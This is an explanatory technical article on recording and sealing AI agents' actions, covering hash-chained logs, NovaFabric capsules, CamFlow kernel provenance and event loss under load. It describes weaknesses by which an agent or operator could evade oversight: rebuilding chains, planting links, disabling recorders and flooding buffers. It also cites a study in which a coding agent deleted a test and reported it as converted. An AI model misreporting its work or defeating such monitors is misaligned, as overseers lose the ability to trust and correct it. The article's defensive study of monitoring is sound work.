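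Forward-secure schemes limit the damage by changing the key. In a simple version, the recorder uses the current key to compute a code for each entry. To change keys, it computes the new key from the old one with a hash function, *k*ₜ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ₜ), and then erases the old one. Someone who breaks in while key 5 is in use can steal it and forge entries from then on. But a hash function can't be run backwards, so the thief can't recover keys 1 to 4 or produce valid codes for altered versions of the entries recorded with those keys.

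A verifier who holds the first key can compute all the others and check every code, so an operator who keeps a copy of that key can rewrite the entire log. The scheme also fails if an old key survives in a backup. An attacker can still delete the end of the log unless someone else knows how long it should be.

### halo-record: a chain without a key

Brian Kuan's halo-record is a small Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. A developer can wrap the agent's main function with one line of code, or connect the package to existing sources such as OpenTelemetry spans. Each record is a line in a file, with a tag that shows how the package obtained it. A record taken from an OpenTelemetry span lacks whatever the span omitted.

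The package's documentation, *halo-record*, gives the exact rule for each hash:

1. Take the record without its own hash, and insert the hash of the previous record. The first record gets 64 zeros.
2. Convert the record to a standard form of JSON, which fixes the order of the fields and the spacing.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the resulting bytes.

The hash chain uses no key, so a customer can check the log without asking the seller of the agent for anything, but anyone who can edit the file can also rebuild the chain. According to the documentation, an operator can delete the records of a bad day and re-seal the chain, and the file will remain consistent.

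Kuan's answer is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly receives the number of records and the latest hash, but never the records themselves. Anyone can run a witness, but Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that one run by the seller proves nothing to the buyer. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, and says current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

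The package stores a hash and a redacted summary of each tool's arguments, not the arguments themselves. The shop can use the hash to check a saved copy of a command that its agent ran, but it can't recover the command from the hash. The documentation says secrets and personal data stay out "by construction", but according to Zorz the redaction matches common patterns, so a customer's name in an unusual format could remain in the summary.

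The announcement, *Halo*, reports 125 software tests and invites readers to delete a line from a sample log, a deletion the package then flags. Deleting a line from the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the last line doesn't, so detecting that requires a witness or some other copy of the line count. Neither check measures how many of an agent's actions reach the log.

### NovaFabric: sealing the record of a whole run

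NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, seals a run as a unit. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes it, each run produces a "capsule", a folder of ordinary files with the model calls, tool calls and other events. The process has five steps:

1. During the run, code that NovaFabric inserts into the agent's process records calls to models, tools and web services. Proxies can do some of this for agents that can't take the extra code.
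2. After the agent's process ends, NovaFabric removes any links and special files it finds in the folder, and records each one as tampering.
3. It scans the files for known patterns of secrets and redacts them.
4. It writes a manifest with a hash of every evidence file.
5. If the operator has turned sealing on, it signs the manifest and adds an entry to an append-only log. It can also obtain a timestamp from an outside authority.

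The second step is there because the agent can write to the capsule's folder during the run. Before version 0.107, an agent could leave a link there that led NovaFabric's secret scanner to rewrite a file elsewhere. The sweep now stops that, but it does not look for ordinary edits to ordinary files. If a script changed a line in the record of model calls halfway through the run, the manifest would contain the hash of the changed file, and the seal would be valid. The seal protects the capsule only from the moment NovaFabric computes the hashes, after the agent has finished.

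By default, the operator signs with a key on the local machine. Cloud key services are available, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels them experimental. A signature proves only that the signer had a certain key, so the verifier also reports how firmly that key is tied to a known identity, from "self-asserted" to a certificate from an outside authority. Anyone can set up a timestamp authority and sign a timestamp with any date and time they choose, so the verifier marks a timestamp as unanchored unless the user names an authority to trust.

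The append-only log uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single root is left. Versions before 0.106 handled an odd number of entries by counting the last one twice, so the log [a, b, c] had the same root as [a, b, c, c]. New logs use a construction that commits to their length. Checking a log of a million entries takes about two seconds because the verifier recomputes the whole tree. The project had promised less than 200 milliseconds, but withdrew the figure because no release had achieved it.

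As with halo-record, an outsider has reason to trust the log only if someone else holds a copy of the root. A capsule can include proof that it belongs to a certain log, but by default nobody has signed or witnessed that log's root, so the proof shows only that the capsule is internally consistent. NovaFabric has an experimental option for witnesses to sign the root. It can also send capsules to storage that blocks deletion until a set date. This would prevent an agent from deleting them, and an operator too if the storage company enforces the date against its own customer.

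If the recorder fails, the agent keeps running. NovaFabric notes any dropped events it detects in a separate file, which the seal also covers, so a reader can learn that the record has gaps. Halting the agent whenever recording stops would give a more complete log, but a full disk could then interrupt business operations.

The two systems make opposite choices about content.

| | halo-record | NovaFabric |
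|---|---|---|
| What it chains or seals | Each record as the agent works | The files of a run, after the run |
| Content it keeps | Hashes and redacted summaries of arguments | Full prompts and responses |
| Who holds the key | Nobody, as there is no key | Normally the operator |
| Outside evidence | An optional witness | An optional timestamp and experimental witnesses |
| Published testing | 125 software tests, as of the announcement | 16,721 software tests, and an evaluation of an earlier release |

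An investigator would learn much more from a NovaFabric capsule, since it shows what the model read before it ran the script. But the capsule is also a better target for a thief. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that the secret scanner misses passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general, and that NovaFabric stores the text of model calls even when set to keep only metadata.

The thousands of software tests check that the code does what its developers intended, but they are no substitute for attacks by outsiders. For example, the project's own list of recent repairs includes one to a server that reported tampered evidence as valid until version 0.107. The companion paper's evaluation came before several changes to the seal, and nobody has repeated it since.

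### Draft standards and the EU AI Act

Several people are trying to standardise hash-chained agent logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a JSON record with required fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action and its outcome. SHA-256 hashes link the records, and signatures are optional. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a competing draft, lists at least five others and says that chaining and signing agent records is not new. Anyone may submit a draft, and none of these is yet a standard.

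Sharif presents the format as a way to meet the EU AI Act. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It does not mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against edits. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the date depends on the outcome. An agent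 that summarises a shop's orders would probably not count as high-risk.

### Valid chains with missing or false entries

A hash chain with an outside witness deals with one of the five failures.

| Failure | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An action outside the instrumented path | No |
| Missing instrumentation | No, though a sudden silence may look suspicious |
| A false entry | No |
| A later edit or deletion | Yes, if the witness received a hash that covers the entry |
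| An entry the recorder never wrote | No |

A witness in halo-record can show that the log still contains every record it had when the latest hash was sent. The documentation says a witness can establish completeness, but this is true only in that narrow sense, because the check cannot detect an action that never produced a record. Numbering the entries has the same limit, since a gap appears only if the recorder assigned a number and then lost the entry.

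False entries are a practical problem even when nobody attacks the log. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent told its user that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A hash-chained log would preserve that false statement, but someone would need a record from another source, such as the history of the files, to find the deletion.

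In the orders run, a recorder in the control loop could produce a chain with valid signatures and an independent witness that still contained nothing about customers.csv or the outside server.

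## CamFlow: recording data flows in the operating system kernel

A recorder inside the agent's control loop can miss what a script the agent runs does, and the script may be able to edit the recorder's log. CamFlow, an open-source system from 2017, instead records from inside the Linux kernel, where a program without administrator rights can't normally switch it off.

CamFlow records whole-system provenance. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) used this term for a record that starts while the kernel is loading, ends at shutdown, and includes processes, pipes and network messages as well as files. In the paper's example, a worm infects a web server, alters the program that runs the site's PHP code, and starts a background process that contacts the attacker. The owner notices the connections, traces the background process back to the point of infection, and follows the record forward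 to the altered program. A history of files alone might omit the background process, leaving the owner no way to link the connections to the infection.

CamFlow had three main predecessors. PASS, the Harvard storage system, recorded activity in the part of the kernel that handles files. Hi-Fi moved the recorder to Linux Security Modules, a framework through which add-on modules such as SELinux can refuse access to files and other resources. The kernel calls these modules at points in its code called hooks, before it carries out an operation. Linux Provenance Modules (LPM, 2015) added a second set of hooks just for provenance, along with defences against attackers who know about the recorder. CamFlow went back to the existing security hooks, mainly to make the code easier to maintain.

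### The reference monitor's three properties

In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues set LPM the goals that J. P. Anderson's 1972 report laid out for a reference monitor:

- **Complete mediation:** every relevant access goes through the monitor.
- **Tamperproofness:** the programs it monitors can't disable or alter it.
- **Verifiability:** it is small and simple enough for someone to check that it has the other two properties.

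A recorder that intercepts system calls has trouble capturing every operation, a property called complete mediation. Pohly and colleagues point out that the kernel does some things without a system call, such as starting the interpreter for a script. Linux also has several calls that do nearly the same thing. A recorder that covers `read` but not `pread64`, for example, misses file reads made through the second call. Security hooks guard access to the file itself, so the same hook can cover both calls.

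LPM placed a provenance hook behind each of more than 170 security hooks. Other researchers had already verified the placement of the security hooks, so Bates and colleagues argued that the verification applied to LPM too. But the security hooks were meant to control access, not track information, and Georget and colleagues showed in 2017 that some information flows pass no hook at all. CamFlow's developers responded with a patch that adds hooks for the missing flows. They had not formally tested CamFlow's coverage against that of PASS or LPM, but in their experience it captured at least as much.

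CamFlow relies on the kernel to prevent tampering, since ordinary programs can't write to the kernel's memory. Changing CamFlow's settings requires a special permission, which an agent running under an ordinary account doesn't have. But an agent with administrator rights could turn recording off with one command.

Pohly and colleagues said Hi-Fi would keep an accurate record even if an attacker took over every program outside the kernel. Bates and colleagues disagreed, because Hi-Fi replaced SELinux and left nothing to enforce a security policy on the rest of the machine. Their own system, LPM, could run alongside SELinux, and they wrote a 135-line policy to protect the programs that store the records.

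Verifiability is the hardest of the three to achieve. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that reads the kernel's source code and works out what graph each hook should produce. People then check the results by hand, which takes considerable knowledge of the kernel. But any code in the Linux kernel can alter any of the kernel's memory, including CamFlow's. Both LPM and CamFlow therefore depend on the whole kernel being trustworthy, and it is far too large to verify by hand.

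### From a system call to a stored record

Suppose the script in the orders run opens customers.csv while CamFlow is recording:

1. The script makes the `open` system call. The kernel finds the inode, its internal structure for the file, and checks the ordinary file permissions.
2. The kernel calls the security modules in a fixed order. CamFlow comes last, so it records only accesses that every other module has allowed.
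3. CamFlow looks up the provenance data attached to the inode and to the script's process, or creates it. This data includes an identifier, a version number and a mark that shows whether to track the object.
4. If the capture policy covers the event, CamFlow writes a record to a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that the kernel reuses once a reader has emptied it.
5. A service outside the kernel, `camflowd`, reads the buffer and converts each record to a standard format, such as PROV's. It then writes the record to a file or sends it to another machine.

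One `open` call can produce several records, because the kernel also checks permissions on each folder in the file's path. CamFlow ignores the activity of `camflowd`, the service that writes the records, because otherwise every record it wrote would produce another.

The order in step 2 keeps the graph from showing accesses that never happened, but it also leaves out refused attempts. If the agent tried to open payroll.csv and the kernel refused, an investigator would have to look for the attempt in a separate security log.

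If `camflowd` can't keep up in step 5, the buffer fills and CamFlow loses records, though it counts how many. LPM instead blocked any operation it couldn't record. An attacker who used up the recorder's resources could therefore halt the whole machine, a risk Bates and colleagues accepted to keep the record accurate.

CamFlow also records network packets. It identifies each packet by fields that normally stay the same in transit, such as the addresses and the TCP sequence number. If both machines run CamFlow, their graphs join at the packet. In the orders run, the outside server presumably doesn't run it, so the graph would end at the message.

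### Why each incoming flow creates a new version

Suppose a process reads a file, sends data through a socket (the kernel's endpoint for a network connection), receives a reply and updates the file. If the graph had only one node for the file and one for the process, it would contain the kind of cycle that caused problems for the PASS team.

CamFlow avoids this by creating a new version of an object whenever information flows into it. Pasquier and colleagues explain the method with this example. In the graph below, F is the file, P is the process, S is the socket, and the arrows point in the direction the data flows.

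```
F1 --read--> P2 --send--> S2 --send--> packet out

packet in --receive--> S3 --receive--> P3 --write--> F2

Versions:  P1 --> P2 --> P3     S1 --> S2 --> S3     F1 --> F2
```

Reading the file turns P1 into P2, because the process may now contain data from the file. Sending turns S1 into S2. The reply then produces S3 and P3, and the final write produces F2.

The arrows lead back from F2 to both the incoming packet and F1, so the updated file may contain data from either. They lead back from the outgoing packet to F1 but not to the incoming packet, because the reply hadn't arrived when the process sent its message. The versions therefore show which flows were possible given the order of events. If the script in the orders run had opened customers.csv only after it contacted the outside server, the graph would have no path from that file to the message.

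Creating a new version of an object for every incoming flow makes the graph large. By 2018, CamFlow created a new version only when an object that had already sent information received more. A script that reads ten files before it writes anything would go through ten new versions under the old rule but none under the new one, and its output would still have the same ten files as ancestors.

CamFlow can also leave out repeated events, so that it records three consecutive reads of the same file as one. The graph still shows where data could have gone, but according to the CamFlow website, an auditor may want to know how often a program read a file, and when.

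### Shared memory and false dependencies

Two processes can ask the kernel for memory that both can use. After setting it up, the kernel is not involved in individual reads and writes, so no hook can record them. Earlier systems recorded only that each process had attached the memory. Someone searching the graph had to ignore data passed through shared memory or work out separately which flows were possible.

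CamFlow instead assumes that any information a process receives may pass into the memory it shares, and that anything it sends may include information from that memory. When a process receives information, CamFlow records a flow from the process to the shared memory. When a process sends information, CamFlow records a flow from the shared memory to the process. Suppose process A reads customers.csv and shares memory with process B, which then sends a message to a server. The graph will contain a path from customers.csv to the message, even if A and B used the shared memory only for a progress counter. CamFlow treats memory-mapped files the same way.

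Ordinary files cause false dependencies too. Bates and colleagues showed this with `mogrify`, which converts many images in one run. LPM couldn't determine which input each output came from, so it treated every output as depending on every input. For 100 images, that makes 10,000 dependencies, of which 100 are real. CamFlow's versions remove some of the false ones. If `mogrify` converts one image at a time, the first output is recorded as depending only on the first input, the second on the first two, and so on, which still leaves 5,050 dependencies.

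An agent's control loop is a worse case because it runs for so long. In the orders run, the script's printed output goes back to the loop. From then on, CamFlow has to treat everything the loop writes or sends as a possible descendant of customers.csv, including commands it issues an hour later for an unrelated task.

The same caution means that changing data doesn't hide where it came from. Bates and colleagues created a file of valid US social security numbers and compressed it. A tool that searches for the pattern of such numbers recognised the original file but not the compressed one. LPM identified both, because the compressed file descended from the original. An agent's paraphrase of a customer complaint would likewise stay linked to the complaint, whereas Meta's value matching would miss the link.

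Programs can remove false dependencies by reporting what they did. Bates and colleagues changed ImageMagick, the software that includes `mogrify`, so that it reported to LPM which input image each output image came from. Before accepting such a report, LPM checks that a hash of the program's file matches a known good value. The match shows that nobody had altered the file when the program started, but an attacker could still take over the program while it runs. The check would be weaker still for an agent written in Python, because the program file would be the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same whatever code it runs.

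### Overhead, data volume and capture policies

Pasquier and colleagues measured CamFlow on a machine with a laptop processor and 6 GB of memory. The table shows some of the results with whole-system recording.

| Test | Without recording | With recording | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close a file | 0.88 µs | 1.59 µs | 80% |
| Start a program | 287 µs | 296 µs | 3% |
| Compile the Linux kernel | 433 s | 442 s | 2% |
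| Simulate a mail server | 71 s | 79 s | 11% |
| Apache web server | 8,235 requests/s | 7,269 requests/s | 12% |
| Redis database, removing list items | 1,442,627 operations/s | 1,120,935 operations/s | 22% |

The 80% increase is only 0.7 microseconds, so an agent would lose less than a second by opening a million files. The overhead is noticeable in programs that do little except make system calls, such as the Redis test, which had the largest slowdown of the server tests. The Apache and Redis results were compared with a kernel that included CamFlow but had recording switched off, so they leave out any slowdown from having CamFlow installed.

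Storage is a bigger problem. Running `wget` to fetch Google's home page produced 12.45 kB of records, excluding packet contents. Using LPM, Bates and colleagues found that compiling the kernel, which took about ten minutes, produced 3.7 GB of records, or 450 MB after compression. At that rate, a machine that compiled software all day would produce more than 500 GB of raw records, or about 63 GB compressed. Few machines are that busy, but coding agents compile and test software repeatedly.

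CamFlow's capture policies let an operator record less by leaving out kinds of events, following only certain files, programs, users or network addresses, or marking a program as "opaque" so that CamFlow ignores it. In the `wget` test, leaving out folders and permission checks reduced the data by 20%. Following only one program can reduce the data far more.

A policy can also track everything that receives information from a chosen file, then everything that receives information from those objects, and so on. The shop could start with customers.csv and ignore most of the machine. This helps find leaks because it follows data out of the file. It is less useful for finding out what went into report.md, since the report may also contain data that didn't come from customers.csv.

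Any of these policies makes the record incomplete. If CamFlow tracked only customers.csv, the lack of a record for payroll.csv would not mean that the agent had never opened it. The sample configuration on CamFlow's website marks bash as opaque. Many agents run their commands through bash, so an operator who copied this configuration unchanged could lose the link between the agent and its commands.

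### How hardware can vouch for the recorder

A customer who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence that the recorder was running. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers, can provide some. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the TPM adds each hash to a register that programs can't directly overwrite. The register's value is like the latest hash in halo-record's chain, except that it covers the software instead of the log. CamFlow is part of the kernel, so a kernel without it would have a different hash and lead to a different final value.

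The customer can then ask for remote attestation. The TPM signs the register's value with a key it holds, and the customer compares that value with the one the correct software should produce. After startup, Linux can continue to hash other code as it loads, such as kernel modules and programs the administrator's account runs.

Bates and colleagues set this up for LPM on a real machine. Pasquier and colleagues recommend that cloud providers use it with CamFlow, but say it isn't strictly part of the system. Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but an attacker who later exploits a kernel flaw can disable the recorder without changing those hashes. Attestation also doesn't protect the log once `camflowd` has written it, so the log still needs an outside witness or storage that blocks deletion.

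### Keeping up with the Linux kernel

Two of CamFlow's seven authors had worked on PASS and LPM, and they report that both teams eventually declared their code unmaintainable. Linux developers constantly change the kernel's internal code, and a recorder spread across many files has to change with it. The second version of PASS took more than two years and several dozen person-months, and about a third of that effort went into moving it to a newer kernel. Neither team ported its system to another kernel release after that, although both wanted to.

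| System | Kernel version | Existing kernel files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 2.6.27 | 87 | 5,100 |
| LPM | 2.6.32 | 74 | 2,294 |
| CamFlow | 4.9.5 | 9 | 2,428 |

CamFlow changed slightly more lines of code than LPM, but in far fewer places. Its developers put nearly all of the code in a separate module and relied on the security framework, which Linux is likely to keep because SELinux and other widely used modules depend on it. Between November 2016 and February 2017, they updated CamFlow for new kernel versions ten times, which took a few hours in total. Seven of the updates needed no changes. This is good evidence for the design, but it covers less than three months, and the people who made the updates were those who knew the code best.

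Pasquier and colleagues wanted CamFlow to become part of the main Linux kernel, which would have shared the maintenance with other kernel developers. This hasn't happened, and CamFlow wasn't among the nine security modules covered by the kernel documentation in May 2026. Operators still have to install a modified kernel, either from packages for Fedora Linux or by building their own. When Linux developers fix a security flaw, operators have to wait for a new CamFlow package or rebuild the kernel.

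In September 2026, CamFlow's website still described the project as actively maintained, but with limited resources and most testing done in virtual machines. Its README describes the code as an academic prototype that is neither complete nor stable. One of the packages hosted on Cloudsmith is for Linux 6.0.5 and dates from October 2022. By October 2026, Linux developers were working on version 7.4. Anyone who wants to use CamFlow with an agent should first check which kernels it supports, then make sure it appears last in the kernel's list of security modules. If it isn't in the list, the kernel starts without it.

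Maintenance may not be the only reason such recorders haven't caught on. *Linux Provenance Modules* (Bates, Butler and Moyer, 2014), written before LPM was finished, attributes this partly to a lack of agreement among researchers, who had proposed recorders for many different parts of the system.

### CamQuery: refusing an access because of its history

Provenance is usually used to explain a leak after it has happened, but CamQuery, which Pasquier and colleagues added to CamFlow in 2018, can use it to stop one. An operator writes a query, a small program that runs each time CamFlow adds to the graph. The query can attach labels to files and processes, pass labels from one to another, and make the kernel block an operation. Blocking is possible because the kernel's security hooks run before the operations they check.

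In the orders run, the shop could label customers.csv as confidential. When the script reads the file, the query passes the label to the script's process. When the script tries to send data to the outside server, the label reaches the socket and the query blocks the operation. If the script first copied the data to another file, and a second program sent that file, the label would pass to the new file and then to the second program.

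LPM could also block transfers, but it searched the graph for a file's ancestors each time. The slowest search took 21 milliseconds in a graph of about 6.5 million nodes. Searches slow down as the graph grows, but CamQuery's checks don't, because they only test whether a label is present. Reading a file took 0.35 microseconds with recording alone and 0.36 with this query running.

Another query signed each part of the graph as CamFlow recorded it, which would make later edits detectable. With that query, the mail-server test took 78% longer than on an ordinary kernel, compared with 14% longer with recording alone. Pasquier and colleagues concluded that signing everything this way was impractical for whole-system provenance.

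Queries can also run outside the kernel, where a slow or faulty one can do less damage. But the data may already have left by the time such a query examines an event, so the query can only raise an alarm.

False dependencies matter more when a query can block operations. The script's printed output passes the label to the control loop, so a simple query would block the loop's next call to the model provider and stop the agent. The shop could exempt the provider's address, but customer data could then leave the machine through the model call.

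CamQuery also assumes that nobody restores the machine from a saved copy, because doing so restores the old labels too. In an example from Pasquier and colleagues, a rule forbids anyone who has read Coca-Cola's recipe to read Pepsi's. A user could read the first recipe, restore the machine from a copy saved beforehand, and then read the second. The same problem could arise with agents if an operator resets their virtual machines between tasks but keeps the model's earlier input.

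### What CamFlow would record of the orders run

With whole-system recording, the graph of the orders run would contain roughly these events, in this order:

| Event | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| The control loop starts a new process, which runs the script | Which program started the script, and with what command |
| The process reads orders.csv and customers.csv | Both files, and the version of each |
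| The process sends packets to an outside address | The server's address, and that both files may have contributed |
| The process writes report.md | A new version of the report, with the same possible sources |
| The process writes to a pipe that the control loop reads | The script's output went back to the agent |

The agent's own log lacked this evidence. If the command names only orders.csv, an investigator can also see that the script opened a file that nobody had passed to it.

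CamFlow's graph would show that the control loop received data from a keyboard or network connection and later exchanged packets with the model provider, but it wouldn't show the user's request. CamFlow can store packet contents, but these would normally be encrypted. An investigator would therefore know that the script read customers.csv, but not whether the user asked for this, the model suggested it or the script had always done so. The graph also wouldn't show which tool call started which process, a problem that ExecWeave addresses.

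CamFlow can add the missing request. Programs with the right permission can write their logs to a special file, and CamFlow attaches each entry to the version of the process that wrote it. Pasquier and colleagues did this with the Apache web server by changing one line of its configuration. If the control loop sent its log there, the user's request and the model's replies would appear in the same graph as the file reads. The agent would still be reporting its own actions, so CamFlow would add a false entry to the graph unchanged.

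## Events that kernel recording misses or gets wrong

A log can be incomplete even if a kernel hook runs at every file access. In CamFlow, as in most such recorders, the hook only writes to a buffer, and an ordinary process has to collect each record before the buffer fills. Researchers have since measured how many records are collected, and how many of those identify the right file or process.

### How a burst fills the buffer

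The part of the recorder that writes to the buffer is called the producer, and the process that empties it is called the consumer. The consumer competes with other processes for processor time, so a program that makes a great many system calls can both fill the buffer and keep the consumer from emptying it.

Suppose the buffer holds *B* records, *a* events arrive per second, and the consumer handles *d* events per second. If *a* is larger than *d*, the buffer fills after *B* / (*a* − *d*) seconds. The recorder then loses a share 1 − *d*/*a* of incoming events until the burst ends.

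For example, a 16 MB buffer holds 100,000 records of 160 bytes each. If 500,000 events arrive per second and the consumer handles 300,000, the buffer fills in half a second. The table compares this buffer with one ten times as large.

| Length of burst | Events | Lost with 16 MB | Lost with 160 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 200,000 | None | None |
| 10 seconds | 5 million | 1.9 million (38%) | 1 million (20%) |
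| 60 seconds | 30 million | 11.9 million (40%) | 11 million (37%) |

The larger buffer roughly halves the loss in a ten-second burst but makes little difference over a minute. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, similarly found that a larger buffer gave only limited help to Sysdig, a widely used recorder. Under an extreme load on a 32-core machine, Sysdig dropped about 99% of events, and it still dropped 88% with the largest buffer it could use without crashing the machine.

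Smaller records help more, because they take up less space and the consumer can store them faster. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) describes a recorder whose records average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd, the Linux audit service. eAudit also batches records on each processor core before moving them to the shared buffer. In the paper's tests, it lost up to 60% of events without batching and none when each batch held at least 18 system calls.

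### Losing history or losing time

When the buffer is full, the recorder can drop new events or make programs wait. Dropping an event could lose the only evidence that a script read customers.csv. Making programs wait preserves the evidence but slows the machine, and Sekar and colleagues warn that operators may then turn the recorder off.

In their own tests, auditd lost no events, but it made one program run five times slower and another eight times slower. The programs ran faster with Sysdig, but it dropped events unless the researchers slowed the programs to about a third of their normal speed. Jiang and colleagues used much heavier loads and found that auditd dropped nearly all events. The same recorder may therefore make programs wait under one load and drop events under another.

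Waiting can also slow programs that didn't cause the delay. When one program produced a flood of events, recorders designed to keep every event slowed other applications by up to 59% on average. A program doesn't need administrator rights to create such a flood, and an ordinary program can do it by accident.

NoDrop, a recorder built by Jiang and colleagues, gives each thread a separate buffer and makes the thread process its own records when the buffer fills, so a busy program mostly slows itself. In their tests, NoDrop lost no events and slowed applications by an average of 6.6% compared with ordinary Linux.

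### What happened to CamFlow's records

In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested open-source recorders with 50,000 web connections, 50,000 file writes and 50,000 program starts. They knew how many events of a certain kind each test should produce, so they could estimate how many were lost.

| Recorder | Builds a provenance graph | Events lost |
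|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | Yes | 95–96% in the network and file tests, none in the process test |
| ConProv | Yes | More than 97% |
| SPADE | Yes | 91–99% |
| eAudit | No | None |

eAudit leaves the work of building a graph until later, which helps it keep up. The tests used each recorder's default settings on virtual machines with an old version of Fedora Linux, so the percentages may not apply to other machines. Sekar and colleagues had earlier found that CamFlow lost about 66% of events in a file test. They also had to slow the process test eightfold before CamFlow could keep up, although Houssel and colleagues saw no loss in that test. The difference may come from the hardware, since one team used a two-core laptop processor and the other a 24-core machine.

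The losses also cast doubt on CamFlow's reported low overhead. Sekar and colleagues measured roughly the same slowdown that CamFlow's developers had published, but they measured it while CamFlow was dropping most events. Dropping events reduces the recorder's work, so overhead figures are hard to interpret without loss rates.

These losses show a gap in the argument that a recorder can inherit complete mediation, the guarantee that every access is checked, from the kernel's security hooks. An access can't go ahead until its check finishes, but it can go ahead when CamFlow's buffer has no room for the record. Signing the records doesn't prevent these losses. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing recorders lost 31–98% of their data under loads at which the paper's own tamper-evident system lost almost none.

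A recorder can also store the wrong file name. Many system calls receive the address of a name in the program's own memory. If the program changes the name after the recorder reads it but before the kernel copies it, the recorder will log a file that the program never opened. According to Houssel and colleagues, 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one address in the program's memory, and in 96 of them the address leads to a file name or similar identifier. CamFlow avoids the problem because its hooks run after the kernel has copied the name. eAudit, which lost no events, is exposed to the problem because it records at the system calls.

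### Venus: slowing programs before the buffer overflows

NoDrop needs a memory-protection feature of Intel processors, and its code supports only an old Linux kernel. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, instead changed the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs next. (The paper first appeared in October 2025 and is due at a conference in April 2027.) Linux's default scheduler is designed to share processor time fairly but doesn't account for whether a recorder is falling behind.

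Their scheduler, Venus, holds back tasks that produce too many events:

1. The recorder's consumer always goes in a primary queue. Other tasks go in that queue or in one of three restricted queues.
2. Each restricted queue has a waiting time. After one of its tasks runs, no other task from that queue can start until the time has passed.
3. If several restricted queues are ready, Venus divides the time since each last ran by its waiting time, and picks the queue with the highest result. If none is ready, it uses the primary queue.

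For example, suppose the waiting times are 2, 4 and 8 time slots, and the queues last ran 3, 9 and 8 slots ago. The results are 1.5, 2.25 and 1, so the second queue goes next.

A small neural network assigns each task to a queue. Its 11 inputs include the number of events the task produces, the number the recorder has dropped and the space left in the buffer. Mao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries assignments and receives a score for the results. One part of the score penalizes the network in proportion to the share of events dropped in the next round. With only this penalty, the network could learn to hold back every program, so the other part rewards it for keeping the processors busy. Training took 81 minutes on average, and each recorder needed its own network.

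The table shows the share of events that Sysdig lost in the two heaviest tests. LAVD and Rusty are alternative schedulers for Linux.

| Scheduler | Searching the disk with many processes | Nginx web server |
|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 39.3% | 5.9% |
| LAVD | 98.5% | 51.4% |
| Rusty | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| Venus | 0% | 0% |

In the six lighter tests, no events were lost under any scheduler. Mao and colleagues also report that eAudit lost no events under the default scheduler, even in the disk search. At these loads, switching to a more efficient recorder prevented loss as well as switching to Venus did.

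Venus prevents losses but can slow programs down. In the two heaviest tests with Sysdig, programs took 49% longer on average than under the default scheduler. The paper also reports that programs ran 3.4% faster than the default on average across all tests, but this figure appears to leave out those two results, since the other gains the paper describes are too small to offset them. In another test, the Redis database received 98% less processor time than under the default scheduler while a busy web server ran in the background.

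Some short exchanges between processes took about 20 times as long with eAudit under Venus. They still took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the network with a simple rule that assigned tasks by how many system calls they had recently made. This version lost no events either, although they had tuned it on the same programs they used for testing. With Sysdig, the network was 12% faster on average than the rule. The waiting queues therefore seem to prevent the losses, while the network limits the slowdown.

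One version of the neural network, which had no information about the recorder's state, lost no events with the 50 search processes used in training but lost 55% of them with 288. The full version passed that test, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it will record every event. A reference monitor is supposed to be simple enough to verify, and nobody can verify from a neural network's weights that it will never let the buffer overflow.

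Venus also treats all events as equally important. Training would penalize the network no more for losing the only record of a script opening customers.csv than for losing one of a thousand writes to a temporary file.

### Improv: records without a file or process

Even if every event reaches the log, some records may not identify the file or process involved. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar looked for such errors in the Transparent Computing datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Many security researchers use these datasets to test methods for tracing attacks. Kimm and colleagues chose recordings from the fifth Transparent Computing exercise, made with a recorder called TRACE, because these were the most complete they had seen.

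| Error | Number found | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown file | 158,850 | Recording began after a program opened the file |
| Unknown process | 11,600 | Recording began after the process or its parent started |
| File with no recorded use | 2,851,321, about 90% of them pipes | The recorder lost track of a pipe's ends |
| Pipe with only reads or only writes | 87,313 | The recorder gave the two ends different names |
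| False path through a terminal or similar device | About 4 billion | The recorder treated the device's input and output as the same data |
| Event out of order | Not counted | The clocks of different processor cores disagreed |

More than 75% of the files in the data had no recorded use. The false paths were a small share of the trillions of paths in the graph, but an investigator could still waste a lot of time on them.

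In the orders run, the script's output returns to the agent's control loop through a pipe. If the recorder gives the pipe's two ends different names, the graph shows the script writing to one pipe and the loop reading from another, so the path from customers.csv to the agent's later messages is lost.

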